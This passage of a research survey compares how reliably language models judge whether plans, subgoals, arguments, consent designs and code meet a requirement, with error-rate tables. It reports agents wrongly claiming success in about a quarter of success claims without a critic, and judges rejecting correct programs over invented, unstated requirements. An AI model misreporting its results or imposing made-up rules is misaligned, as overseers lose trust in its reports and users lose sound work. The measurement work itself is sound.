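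GPT-5.5's result suggests a false rejection rate of about 13% and a false acceptance rate below 5%, but the second figure overstates how well the model detects gaps in an argument. The unsupported statements concern matters that the premises never mention, so a simple program that only checks whether a statement's content occurs in the premises identifies 94.6% of them. Such a program would miss the gap in the Frank Vincent argument, because every part of that conclusion occurs in the premises.

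*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared automated verdicts on the steps of written proofs with those of human experts. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts on 86.1% of steps and 83.9% of whole proofs, even with a reference solution. When a model instead translated each step into logic and the theorem prover Prover9 checked it, agreement rose to between 97.6% and 98.8% of steps and about 95% of proofs. The J.P. Morgan team found the opposite with GPT-5 and NuSMV. The difference may lie in the material, because Wu and colleagues generated their problems from logical formulas and showed the translating model examples of matching formulas and sentences, which ordinary arguments don't come with.

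### Checking against a list of required facts

In some fields, an official text specifies which facts are needed to draw a conclusion. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading AI platforms on claims for unemployment benefits in Colorado, where state law and the labour department's guidance set out the facts an official needs. The researchers wrote some cases with all the necessary facts and others with something missing, for which the right answer was "inconclusive". The platforms could consult both the law and the guidance. On the incomplete cases, they answered correctly only 15% of the time on average, and most of their errors were to decide the claim anyway. Stricter instructions reduced this error but also made the models withhold decisions in clear cases.

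The researchers' own method makes the model draw up a checklist before it decides. The model collects the facts *F* from the case and the requirements *R* from the legal texts, and then lists the gaps:

*G* = {*r* ∈ *R* : the facts *F* do not satisfy *r*}

It may decide the claim only if *G* is empty. This raised accuracy over all cases to 89%. A planner could check subgoals in the same way if it had a list of everything the goal requires. The judge would miss whatever the list left out, as it would with a PDDL description.

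## Judging requirements: GDPR consent rules and goal refinement links

European privacy law also has an official text that a judge can consult. When a company relies on people's consent to use their data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets several conditions for how it obtains that consent. Santos and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge whether mobile app designs met eight requirements drawn from these conditions.

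### Guidance as domain knowledge

Each query contained a specification, domain knowledge and a requirement, which correspond to S, K and R in Zave and Jackson's formula. The specification described an app and listed its design practices, such as a consent screen where users can accept a personalized video feed but decline the video editing tools. The domain knowledge was a short definition of one condition, which the researchers wrote from 30 pages of guidance by the European Data Protection Board. The requirement was a single sentence, such as "The data subject can choose which data processing purposes they accept".

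The guidance supplies facts that a design description leaves out. Suppose an app makes users accept terms and conditions that include the use of their location. Under the guidance, this bundling matters only if the app doesn't need the location to provide its service. A judge without the guidance would have to rely on what it learned about the law in training.

Consent must also be "freely given", which the researchers refined into four conditions using these statements:

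- P: there is a power imbalance between the user and the company
- C: the use of data is bundled with other contract terms
- G: the user can choose which purposes to accept
- D: the user can refuse or withdraw consent without detriment.

P and C describe faults, while G and D describe what should be true. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", consent is therefore freely given if

¬P ∧ ¬C ∧ G ∧ D

Santos and colleagues print ¬D instead of D in their formula for freely given consent. Under that formula, an app's users can give consent freely only if the app punishes them for refusing. The condition is called "Detriment", which probably made the negation look natural. Their longer formula for valid consent also contains the letters E and B, which don't match anything in their list of requirements.

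The formula may also be too strict about power. According to the researchers' summary of the guidance, an employer, for example, can obtain free consent by showing that refusal causes no detriment. With that exception, the condition on power becomes "¬P or D", which is redundant when D is already required.

These slips did not affect the test results, because the models judged each requirement separately. But they show how easy it is to make mistakes when turning a refinement into logic. Nobody asked GPT-4 whether the four conditions together amount to freely given consent, which would have tested joint sufficiency.

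### GPT-4's verdicts on consent

The researchers tried two wordings of the request. One used the terms "specification" and "requirement" from requirements theory, and the other used "scenario" and "statement". They also inverted each requirement, for example to "data processing is not limited to specific purposes", which switched the correct answer between true and false. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

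| | GPT-3.5, theory wording | GPT-3.5, generic wording | GPT-3.5, generic wording with a worked example | GPT-4, theory wording | GPT-4, generic wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design satisfies the requirement | 88.9 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 95.2 |
| Design does not satisfy it | 48.6 | 71.6 | 89.6 | 93.2 | 88.8 |
| Requirement as first written | 63.3 | 84.1 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| Requirement inverted | 88.9 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 97.2 | 94.0 |
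| All verdicts | 76.1 | 84.1 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 93.2 |

The generic wording worked better only for GPT-3.5, although Santos and colleagues conclude that it works better in general. With the theory wording, GPT-3.5 was wrong about half of the unsatisfied requirements, while GPT-4 did better than it had with the generic wording. In the table of results, GPT-4's 97.2% accuracy after inversion covers all designs, satisfied and unsatisfied, but the paper's summary presents it as accuracy on unsatisfied requirements.

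GPT-4's error rates on unsatisfied requirements (6.8%) and satisfied ones (3.3%) are close to its rates of false acceptance and false rejection, respectively. The match is not exact because two of the eight requirements describe faults. A design that "satisfies" the statement about bundling, for example, has flawed consent.

Bundling was also the hardest requirement to judge. With the theory wording, GPT-4 judged bundling correctly 79.7% of the time and each of the other requirements at least 95% of the time, so more than half of its errors were about bundling. The people who labelled the designs disagreed mostly about bundling and power imbalance. In one case, they could not agree whether an app bundled consent by making users accept its terms before using it.

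Three researchers first tried their definitions on 18 examples from the official guidance. They began with a kappa of 0.47, which is only moderate agreement, and reached full agreement after discussion. Two others then labelled the app designs. Their kappa was 0.50 on the first 16 designs and 0.76 on the rest, and it rose to 0.91 after they discussed some of the remaining disagreements.

GPT-3.5 wrote all of these designs. The researchers gave it short scenarios based on real app descriptions and instructed it to list practices that would satisfy or violate a given requirement. Of the 384 designs, 256 included a statement about whether the requirement was met, for example that the granularity requirement "is not fulfilled". The researchers considered 66 of the designs potentially leading, so GPT-4 may sometimes have copied the answer from the text.

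### Why a missing practice could escape the test

Santos and colleagues count a requirement as satisfied if none of the listed practices violates it. Read literally, this rule lets a design that never mentions withdrawing consent satisfy the requirement that withdrawal be easy. Joint sufficiency is a stricter standard, because the listed practices must together ensure that the requirement is met.

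The inverted requirements have a similar problem. If a design doesn't mention withdrawing consent, it implies neither that users can withdraw it nor that they can't. Yet the researchers assume that a requirement fails to follow from a design exactly when its opposite does follow.

The people who coded the official examples could mark a case as missing information, but GPT-4 could answer only true or false. Its scores therefore mostly measure how well it recognizes practices that fulfil or break a rule, and give little evidence of whether it would notice a practice that nobody had listed.

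### Code that meets its requirement

Programs make a cleaner test because researchers can run them to check whether they meet the requirement. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave models short Python programs that were supposed to be correct and asked whether each met its written requirement. On a collection called HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 47.6% of the programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 78.0% when it also had to explain its answer, and 89.0% when it had to explain any fault and fix it.

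That test included no faulty programs, so a judge that always answered yes would have scored perfectly. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) paired each correct program with a faulty one and measured how often models rejected correct programs and accepted faulty ones. The table gives the percentages for HumanEval.

| | False rejection: verdict only | False rejection: with explanation | False rejection: with explanation and fix | False acceptance: verdict only | False acceptance: with explanation and fix |
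|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

The longest request made every model stricter. It reduced false acceptance by a few points in most cases, but usually increased false rejection by much more. GPT-4o's rate for the shortest request was 26.2%, compared with 47.6% in the earlier test on the same collection, so the exact figures are not very stable.

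Asking for an explanation made the verdicts worse, although step-by-step reasoning had helped GPT-4 with the Game of 24 and Gemini with Blocksworld. The order probably matters, because Jin and Chen's prompt asked for the verdict first, so the explanation could not inform it. But the prompt also told the model, before it gave a verdict, to explain and fix any fault, which may have suggested that there was one.

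*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether it matters if models give their reason before or after their verdict when judging code that describes computer chips. For three models that gave short answers, putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the code's logic, but still give the verdict first, lowered accuracy by 1 point. Both changes together raised it by 11 to 16 points, mostly because the models rejected correct code less often. With the verdict first, Google's Gemma 4 called one piece of code correct, then worked through its logic and concluded that it was faulty.

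The request can also direct a model's attention to the requirement. Jin and Chen (2025) had models list what the program had to do and then check each item, as in the checklist for unemployment claims. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 28.0%. It fell to 14.6% when GPT-4o instead described what the program should do and what it actually did, then compared the two. The gains were less consistent on the other collections, and because the tests included no faulty programs, we can't know whether these requests also made GPT-4o accept more bad code.

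### Invented requirements and wrong labels

Jin and Chen (2026) sorted the reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2%, the model reported a logic error in the program, often without giving an input that would reveal it. In 14.1%, it rejected the program for violating an unstated requirement. Mahmud's judges did this too, with invented rules about timing or coding style. A judge of subgoals could similarly reject a sufficient set because it lacks something the goal doesn't need, such as the name of the vaccine driver.

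However, some of the rejected programs were faulty. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and examined the supposedly correct programs. In MBPP, another of the three collections, the released test code defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded would pass. Farrag removed programs that failed stronger tests, but later found faults in 79 of the 424 that remained.

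One of the written requirements was also wrong. The task was to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, but its example gave 4 as the answer for 5. The factorial of 4 is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

Correcting the labels considerably lowered the measured rate of false rejection. With the longest request, the models in the original study had rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. Farrag's models rejected 20.3% under the same scoring, 16.0% after the first check of the labels (which also added Java programs), and 5.9% after the second. The last figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a model had rejected. False acceptance was about 1% in all the checked sets. The longest request still caused more false rejection than the shortest, but by only 2.2 percentage points on the most carefully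 checked labels.

Even a low rate of false rejection can produce many false alarms when most programs are correct. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 programs are faulty, the longest request would lead the model to reject 9.9 faulty programs and 5.3 correct ones, so about a third of the rejections would be wrong.

The errors on chip designs had a similar balance. Across 12 models, Mahmud counted 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances on equal numbers of correct and faulty designs. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct designs, GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% and GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8%. All but one of the models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty designs.

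The models also accepted faulty code more often when a language model had made the mistake while writing it than when the fault was a single deliberate change. On the 42 designs that had both kinds of faulty version, they accepted 28 of 504 versions of the first kind and 9 of 504 of the second. Tests that create insufficient refinements by altering sound ones may therefore overstate how well judges would catch a planner's own mistakes.

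The critiques have improved too. In Farrag's study, judging models found that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted fault, whereas GPT-4's critiques of Blocksworld plans were seldom that accurate. Asking for a fix still carries some risk when the verdict is wrong, since 17.5% of the proposed changes to programs labelled correct failed the tests or did not run.

These results are encouraging for judging whether a written artifact does its job. But a judge can't follow a set of subgoals step by step, as it can a program or a classical plan.

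Some of the faults in the code were omissions, such as a missing check. Jin and Chen found that 81% of the explanations for rejecting these programs correctly described the fault as missing logic, the best result for any type of fault. This may partly reflect a tendency to describe faults as omissions. In one published example, the model described the fault as missing logic when the actual fault was a loop that stopped at the wrong number.

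### Links between goals

*Generative Goal Modeling* (Sharfuddin and Breaux, 2025) studied a task closer to the structure of a refinement. The researchers collected interviews in which students described how they used apps for email, travel and other purposes. GPT-4o extracted goals from the transcripts, added a few that seemed to be implied, and recorded in code which goals refined which. It built ten such goal models for each of 15 interviews.

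They then sampled 550 pairs of goals and labelled each one according to whether either goal refined the other. GPT-4o had linked 300 of these pairs, including 73 false acceptances, and left 250 unlinked, including 80 false rejections. Its accuracy was 72.2%. It had linked 30% of the pairs that should have been left unlinked and missed 26% of those that should have been linked.

The 26% depends heavily on the sample, in which linked pairs were far more common than in a typical goal model. GPT-4o declared about 16 links per goal model. A goal model with 20 goals has 190 possible pairs, so GPT-4o would leave about 174 unlinked. If 32% of those belonged together, as in the sample, it would miss about 56 links and get about 12 right. GPT-4o was also building a goal model rather than judging every pair, so leaving out a link was not an explicit verdict against it.

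The 72.2% accuracy ignores the direction of the links. The error analysis lists 35 cases in which GPT-4o linked the right pair of goals but made the broader goal a refinement of the more specific one. These seem to count as correct, and counting them as errors would lower the accuracy to 65.8%. A planner needs the right direction, because achieving a subgoal should help achieve its parent.

People found these judgements difficult as well. On the first 50 pairs, the two researchers had a kappa of only 0.29. They then agreed on four rules:

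- a goal refines another if the other describes the activity in broader terms
- a goal refines another if it is a step in the process that the other describes
- a goal refines another if it is how the system supports an action that the other describes
- two goals are equivalent if they describe the same action, even if one adds a further action or condition.

The two annotators had a kappa of 0.71 on another 50 pairs. One of them labelled the remaining 450 alone, so their agreement on most of the data is unknown.

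### Why correct links are not enough

Requirements engineers distinguish AND-refinements, in which the subgoals achieve the parent goal together, from OR-refinements, in which each alternative achieves it alone. Sharfuddin and Breaux say their definition covers only OR-refinements, but their second rule also accepts a single step in a process. A step usually doesn't achieve the parent goal alone, so a correct link in their data may be neither kind of refinement.

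In the vaccine example, all four subgoals link correctly to the parent goal under the second rule, because dispatch, arrival, receipt and keeping the vaccine cold are all parts of delivering usable vaccine. If the planner deletes the subgoal about keeping the vaccine cold, the other three links are still correct. A judge that approves every link is therefore 100% accurate both before and after the deletion, even though the three remaining subgoals are no longer sufficient. Checking more pairs would not reveal the problem, because no pair includes the missing subgoal.

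One of GPT-4o's published goal models has a similar weakness. It links the goal "Organize and classify incoming emails" to the subgoal of understanding and summarizing emails. Even if that link counts as correct, an app could summarize every email perfectly without sorting any of them.

Greater detail is not evidence of sufficiency either, because a long list of specific subgoals can still omit an essential one. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) used goal models to compare interviewers who had AI assistance with trained interviewers who did not. The share of goals at the lowest level was 0.653 with AI and 0.598 without. This share measures only how finely the interviews broke goals down.

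No published study appears to have directly tested whether a language model can spot an incomplete refinement in KAOS, a goal modelling method. Sharfuddin and Breaux had GPT-4o write goals in KAOS notation but left this test for later work. In the earlier study of household robots, they had a model produce plans as refinement graphs, but people judged whether the resulting programs were correct.

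Such a test would be easy to set up, because formal tools can check whether a KAOS refinement is complete. Researchers could show a model van Lamsweerde's two subgoals for moving a train to the next block and, separately, the repaired set of three. A model that can judge whether subgoals together achieve a goal would reject the first set, explaining that the train might roll back, and accept the second.

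## Checks for missing subtasks in agent planners

In many recent systems, a planner, usually a language model, splits a user's request into subtasks and gives them to agents to carry out right away. The agents are models with tools such as a search engine. If a subtask is missing, the user may find out only from a wrong answer. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that checks its list for missing subtasks before using it.

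### Matching subtasks to the request

The system has four agents, which write code, do mathematics, search the web and answer from common sense. Li and colleagues set three requirements for the subtasks:

- solvability: at least one agent can complete each subtask alone
- completeness: the subtasks together include all the necessary information from the request
- non-redundancy: no subtask is irrelevant or repeats another.

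Solvability resembles van Lamsweerde's realizability, and non-redundancy resembles his minimality. But completeness here means only that the list of subtasks preserves the contents of the request, whereas van Lamsweerde uses it to mean that the subgoals together are sufficient for the goal.

Even when the planner was instructed to meet these requirements, more than 15% of requests in early experiments led to incomplete or redundant lists. The researchers therefore added a detector, a language model with its own prompt. It extracts the key elements of the request, such as nouns and numbers, and checks whether a subtask addresses each one. It also compares the subtasks to find repetition. If it finds a fault, it suggests what to add or remove, and the planner revises the list.

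In one example in the prompt, a plane that can carry 300 passengers flies full from Brazil to Nigeria and returns with 75% of its seats filled. The user asks how many passengers it carried in total. The plan is to find the number on the way out, find the number on the way back, and add them. No subtask mentions the 300-passenger capacity, so the model answer is that the plan is incomplete and that the first two subtasks should include this figure.

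This omission matters because an agent sees only its own subtask and earlier results, so the mathematics agent cannot work out 75% of an unknown number. A check for coverage can therefore find real gaps when a request contains nearly everything needed to answer it, as many arithmetic problems do.

The paper describes the detector as also checking for subtasks that contribute nothing, but the prompt covers only whether two subtasks contain identical information. A useless subtask could therefore pass if it doesn't duplicate another.

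### Better answers and accurate verdicts

Li and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time to measure how much each contributes. They tested each version on 292 questions that require looking up facts and calculating with them. The reward model in the table is a small network that predicts whether an agent can solve a subtask.

| Version | Correct answers | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.7% | 3.3 hours |
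| Without the detector | 36.6% | 2.6 hours |
| Without the reward model | 38.7% | 3.2 hours |
| Without records of the agents' past successes | 41.1% | 3.1 hours |

Removing the detector caused the largest drop, 7.1 points or about 21 questions. This is good evidence that the detector is useful, but it doesn't show how often the detector is wrong. A detector that called every list incomplete would have a false rejection rate of 100%, yet the answers might still improve, because copying more of the request into the subtasks gives the agents more information. A detector with perfect verdicts could also fail to help if the planner revised the lists badly.

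To measure the detector's false acceptances and false rejections, people would have to label the lists before any revision and compare their labels with its verdicts. The paper reports no such test. It does report that a language model judged 82.2% of GPT-4o's finished lists complete, and 96.9% of the full system's. These scores measure the lists after revision, not the accuracy of the detector's verdicts, and a model that grades by the same idea of completeness as the detector is likely to miss the same gaps.

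### Steps that the request never mentions

Given the three original vaccine subgoals, the detector might suggest adding the missing word "usable" to the dispatch subgoal. But the request doesn't mention temperature, so matching the request's elements to subgoals wouldn't reveal that one about keeping the vaccine cold is missing.

One of the paper's examples has a similar gap. A user asks how much tin, mixed with 100 kg of copper, would lower the mixture's melting point to 800 °C. Li and colleagues recommend looking up the melting points of tin and then copper, and then calculating the amount. These subtasks cover both metals, the weight and the temperature. But an alloy's melting point doesn't follow from those of its ingredients. Tin-lead solder, for example, can melt at a lower temperature than either metal. The plan has no subtask for finding out how the melting point of a copper-tin mixture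 varies with its proportions, so it works only if the mathematics agent can supply that information.

An additional check comes closer to testing sufficiency. Before an agent starts a subtask, the detector judges whether the available results are enough to complete it. If the subtask is to add the populations of China and the United States but only China's is available, the detector identifies the missing figure and the planner adds a subtask to find it. Adding this check raised the share of correct answers from 43.7% to 46.2%.

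The check can add steps that the request never mentions, but it considers only what each listed subtask needs. For example, it might show that delivering the vaccine by Friday requires a truck, but it would miss that the vaccine must be kept cold, because warm vaccine can still arrive on time.

### Subgoals that "collectively advance" their parent

A judge can also compare a group of subgoals directly with their parent goal. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to a program that turns recordings of computer work into a tree of objectives. For each objective, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether "child subgoals collectively advance the parent objective".

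The word "collectively" makes the judge consider the subgoals together, unlike a check of single links. But "advance" is a much weaker requirement than "achieve". The three original vaccine subgoals clearly advance the delivery of usable vaccine, so a judge that followed the wording would be right to pass them. A separate coverage score measures whether the subgoals include all major phases of the recorded work, so it would not fall if they left out a step that the person at the computer also forgot.

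Jiang and colleagues compared the judges with people only by pass rate. On the same sample of objectives from 20 recordings, one annotator passed 100.0% and the other 93.9%, while GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% and Claude passed 97.0%. These percentages fit a sample of 99 objectives, in which case the first annotator would have rejected none, the second six, GPT-5.5 five and Claude three.

The judges and the annotators may have rejected different objectives even though their pass rates were similar. Only one of the two annotators rejected any objectives, so a judge that passed everything would have matched the other perfectly. With so few rejections, the comparison cannot show how often the models accept a bad group of subgoals.

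The models' grades also differed for simpler methods. GPT-5.5 passed 97.3% of the objectives that GPT-5.4 wrote from a single prompt, while Claude passed 75.3%. For summaries made with an older tool, GPT-5.5 passed 62.2% and Claude passed 92.8%. Neither model was consistently stricter, so they may have interpreted the check differently.

Vague subgoals also have an advantage here. One version of the program produced 8.6 objectives per recording, and GPT-5.5 passed 99.1% of them. The full method produced 19.5, of which 92.6% passed. The researchers attribute the first version's higher pass rate partly to coarser objectives being easier to pass.

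### Labels from running the plan

Researchers can avoid some of these disagreements by carrying out the subgoals and seeing what happens. *LLM-BabyBench* does this in a simulated world of rooms, doors and coloured objects. The model receives a mission and a complete description of the world, and splits the mission into subgoals of five types: go next to something, open, close, pick up and drop.

A program called the executor then carries out the subgoals. When it meets an obstacle, such as a closed door, it can insert its own subgoals. It never receives the mission, so it cannot add subgoals for a part of the mission that the model left out.

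In one case, the mission was to put a box next to a red door and pick up a yellow ball. The executor's own solution had 20 subgoals, including five door openings. Kimi-K2.5 gave six, which amount to going to the box, picking it up, carrying it to the red door, dropping it, going to the ball and picking it up. This outline is reasonable and covers every object in the mission, but it includes no door openings, although the world had eight doors, one of them locked. The executor had to open three doors before it could start the model's first subgoal. It inserted 17 subgoals in all, and the mission was still incomplete when the run ended.

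In another case, GPT-5.4 included a subgoal to open the red door named in its mission but none to open the other doors on the route. The executor inserted 11 subgoals, including three door openings, and completed the mission. This pattern was common in missions that took the executor ten or more subgoals, where models supplied only 23% of the required door openings. A detector that matched subgoals to the mission's wording would not have flagged the missing ones.

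The table lists the mission success rate when the executor could insert no subgoals, then the rate when it could insert any number.

| Subgoals in the executor's own solution | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 94.9% / 96.9% | 92.1% / 96.2% | 90.1% / 97.7% |
| 3–4 | 70.9% / 75.5% | 57.8% / 85.3% | 41.6% / 74.6% |
| 5–6 | 58.9% / 88.9% | 21.1% / 88.9% | 6.7% / 86.7% |
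| 7–9 | 36.6% / 74.2% | 5.4% / 78.5% | 0% / 74.2% |
| 10 or more | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 71.9% | 0% / 56.1% |

These figures measure how well models write lists of subgoals. None of the models had to judge a list, and a model that leaves out a door when writing a list might still detect the omission when asked to check.

But the same runs could provide labels for testing judges. Seven models wrote 6,720 lists, of which about 52% succeeded without help and 82% with it. A researcher could show a judge the world, the mission and a list, ask whether the list is sufficient, and compare the verdict with the result of the run. The researcher could also compare the judge's critique with the inserted subgoals to see whether it identified what was missing.

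The researcher would first have to decide whether a list must succeed without help, when carried out exactly as written, or may succeed with help, as long as somebody takes care of the means. The second is closer to joint sufficiency. Opening a door on the way to a key is a means of reaching the key, just as dispatch is a means to the vaccine's arrival. GPT-5.4's list was therefore enough only for an executor that opens doors without being told to, so the judge needs information about which kind of executor will carry out the plan.

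Some of the labels would also be wrong or debatable. The executor adds a "drop" after every mission that involves picking something up, even when dropping the object achieves nothing, so a good list without that subgoal can count as needing help. The instruction to go next to a position was ambiguous. Some models gave the position of the door, as intended, while others gave the square beside it, which left the agent one square too far away. In missions to open a door, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 93% of the time when it gave the door's position and 6% when it gave the square beside it, even with unlimited help.

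A run also follows only one course of events. If all the subgoals are met and the goal still fails, the run proves that the subgoals are insufficient. A successful run is much weaker evidence that they are sufficient. On a cold day, for example, the three original vaccine subgoals might well deliver usable vaccine even though they are insufficient in general.

### Agents' claims checked against a formal model

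Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared agents' claims with a formal model that the agents could not see. For agents that acted step by step, a run ended when the agent declared the goal achieved or impossible, attempted an impossible action, or used up its allowance of calls.

The paper gives no separate count of false claims of success, but readers can calculate one from its other figures. The table covers 160 runs on solvable tasks with the basic agent and 160 with the critic mentioned earlier, which had to approve every action and every final claim.

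| How the run ended | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Success, correctly claimed | 37 | 31 |
| Success, wrongly claimed | 14 or 15 | 0 |
| Impossible action | 107 | 105 |
| No calls left | 1 | 24 |

More than a quarter of the agents' claims of success were false without the critic, and none were false with it. That result may overstate how well self-verification worked, because the critic also approved an impossible action in 105 runs and there were fewer successes with it. Some of the 24 agents that ran out of calls may have achieved the goal but failed to get the critic's approval to say so, though the published figures don't show how many.

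Models very rarely claimed that a goal was impossible, but they were almost always right when they did. The tests included ten unsolvable tasks, such as delivering a package in a city after the researchers had removed the city's only truck. Across all models and methods, models correctly claimed impossibility in 32 of 360 attempts at these tasks and falsely claimed it in one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. The correct claims came from few tasks. Models that wrote a whole plan in advance made 22 of these claims, 13 of which concerned a robot that had no free gripper and so could never pick anything up.

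These were older models, and newer ones that reason at length may recognize impossible goals more often. Unsolvable tasks would be convenient for testing how well the newer models judge plans, because any plan for such a task is known to be insufficient without running it.

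## How the error rates compare and how errors add up

This table lists error rates from the experiments so far, in percent. The last column, Youden's index, is 100 minus the sum of the two error rates. A judge that is always right has an index of 100, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the right answers has about 0.

| Model | Study | What it judged | Source of the right answers | False acceptance | False rejection | Youden's index |
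|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023 | Its own final Blocksworld plans | VAL | 84.4 | 1.8 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, 2024 | A fixed set of Blocksworld plans | VAL | 18.6 | 15.5 | 66 |
| GPT-4 | Same study | Mystery Blocksworld plans | VAL | 0.5 | 97.1 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bohnet and colleagues, 2025 | Its own Blocksworld plans | VAL | not reported | "very rare" | – |
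| GPT-4o | Ramani and colleagues, 2025 | PlanBench plans | PlanBench labels | 2.9 | 32.0 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | Same study | PlanBench plans | PlanBench labels | 0.5 | 0.4 | 99 |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | Same study | PlanBench plans | PlanBench labels | 0.7 | 6.7 | 93 |
| GPT-4 | Weir and colleagues, 2024 | Arguments about school science | Annotators | about 27 | 10 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | Same study | Arguments from HotpotQA | Annotators | about 28 | 26 | 46 |
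| GPT-4o | Cheng and colleagues, 2025 | Evidence about school science | Complete sets with parts removed | 65.6 | 2.6 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | Same study | Evidence from HotpotQA | Complete sets with parts removed | 25.2 | 17.8 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | Santos and colleagues, 2024 | App designs and consent rules | Annotators | about 7 | about 3 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | Sharfuddin and Breaux, 2025 | Links between pairs of goals | Annotators | 30 | 26 | 44 |
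| GPT-4o | Jin and Chen, 2026 | Short programs | Program tests | 2.4 | 26.2 | 71 |
| Six newer models | Farrag, 2026 | Short programs | Tests and corrected labels | about 1 | 5.9 | 93 |

### Which figures can be compared

Neither error rate is very informative alone. GPT-4's false acceptance rate in Mystery Blocksworld is as low as GPT-5's on PlanBench, but its index is only 2 because it rejected nearly every plan. GPT-4 on Blocksworld plans and GPT-4o on PlanBench plans have almost the same index, although GPT-4o accepted far fewer invalid plans and rejected twice as many valid ones.

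The safest comparisons are within one study, where the judges saw the same cases and were scored against the same labels. The 84.4% covers only the last plan in each loop, so it can't be compared with any other figure. The false acceptance rates for arguments are estimates, and the consent figures mostly measure whether GPT-4 recognizes practices that follow or break a rule.

Only the four rows on arguments and evidence test whether several statements are enough together. Their indices range from 32 to 63, far below GPT-5's 99 on plans. All four results come from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so a newer model might do much better.

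### Four possible reasons for the spread

The judges differed in model generation, in whether they received explicit preconditions, in how they checked, and in how clear the standard was.

Ramani and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the model. On the same plans, GPT-5 made about a sixth as many false acceptances as GPT-4o and almost no false rejections. But GPT-5 reasons before it answers, even at low effort, so it may also have checked the plans differently. Santos and colleagues also kept the wording fixed when they replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes.

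There is much less evidence on explicit preconditions. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the domain definition for the familiar Blocksworld problems, the share solved fell by about five percentage points, not much more than the 3.4-point drop when they only made the model's answers slightly more random.

The evidence is strongest for the checking procedure. With the same model and problems, removing the instructions to check each action lowered the share solved by a further 17 percentage points. Changing the procedure can also make results worse, as it did when GPT-5 translated plans for NuSMV.

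Weir and colleagues varied how clearly the standard was stated by giving GPT-4 either a plain question or a detailed rubric with examples. On science arguments, the rubric reduced both kinds of error and raised the index from about 32 to 63. On HotpotQA, the rubric only made GPT-4 stricter, and the index stayed just below 50.

Clearer instructions don't help if the people who label the cases disagree about the right answer. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) recommends grouping cases by how much the human raters agree. Within each group, it compares the judge with a human whose rating was left out of the reference label. If the judge disagrees with the label no more often than that person does, its disagreements may not be mistakes. Wrong labels matter too, as Farrag found when correcting the programs' labels.

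The model, the request, the plans and the scoring all changed between the first GPT-4 experiment and the GPT-5 one. No study varied all four separately, so we can't say how much each contributed to the fall from 84.4% to 0.5%.

### How far to trust an acceptance

A planner doesn't know which refinements are sound, meaning that their subgoals are jointly sufficient. It sees only the verdict, so it needs to know what share of the accepted refinements are sound. Let *p* be the share of all proposed refinements that are sound. The judge accepts a share *p*(1 − *FR*) that are sound and a share (1 − *p*)*FA* that are not. Therefore

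share of accepted refinements that are sound = *p*(1 − *FR*) / (*p*(1 − *FR*) + (1 − *p*)*FA*)

The table applies this to a good planner and a weak one, with 90% and 27% sound refinements respectively. The 27% is the share of arguments that Weir and colleagues found sufficient. For the judge, the table uses GPT-4's error rates on the fixed set of Blocksworld plans.

| | Good planner | Weak planner |
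|---|---|---|
| Refinements that are sound before judging | 90% | 27% |
| Accepted refinements that are sound | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Rejected refinements that were sound | 63.1% | 6.6% |

About one in 42 of the good planner's accepted refinements is unsound. With the weak planner, the same judge more than doubles the share of sound refinements, but more than a third of those it accepts are still unsound. Its rejections are more reliable with the weak planner, whose rejected refinements are nearly all unsound. Most of the refinements it rejects from the good planner are sound.

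The same rule is simpler in terms of odds, the number of sound refinements for each unsound one. An acceptance multiplies the odds by (1 − *FR*)/*FA*, which is about 4.6 for this judge. With GPT-5's error rates on PlanBench, the factor would be about 200, and 98.7% of the weak planner's accepted refinements would be sound. But nobody has shown that GPT-5's error rates are this low on goals in ordinary language.

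A designer who knows the judge's error rates can estimate *p* from the share of refinements it accepts. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, use this relation to estimate how often different models' answers are right. With *A* for the share that the judge accepts,

*p* = (*A* − *FA*) / (1 − *FR* − *FA*)

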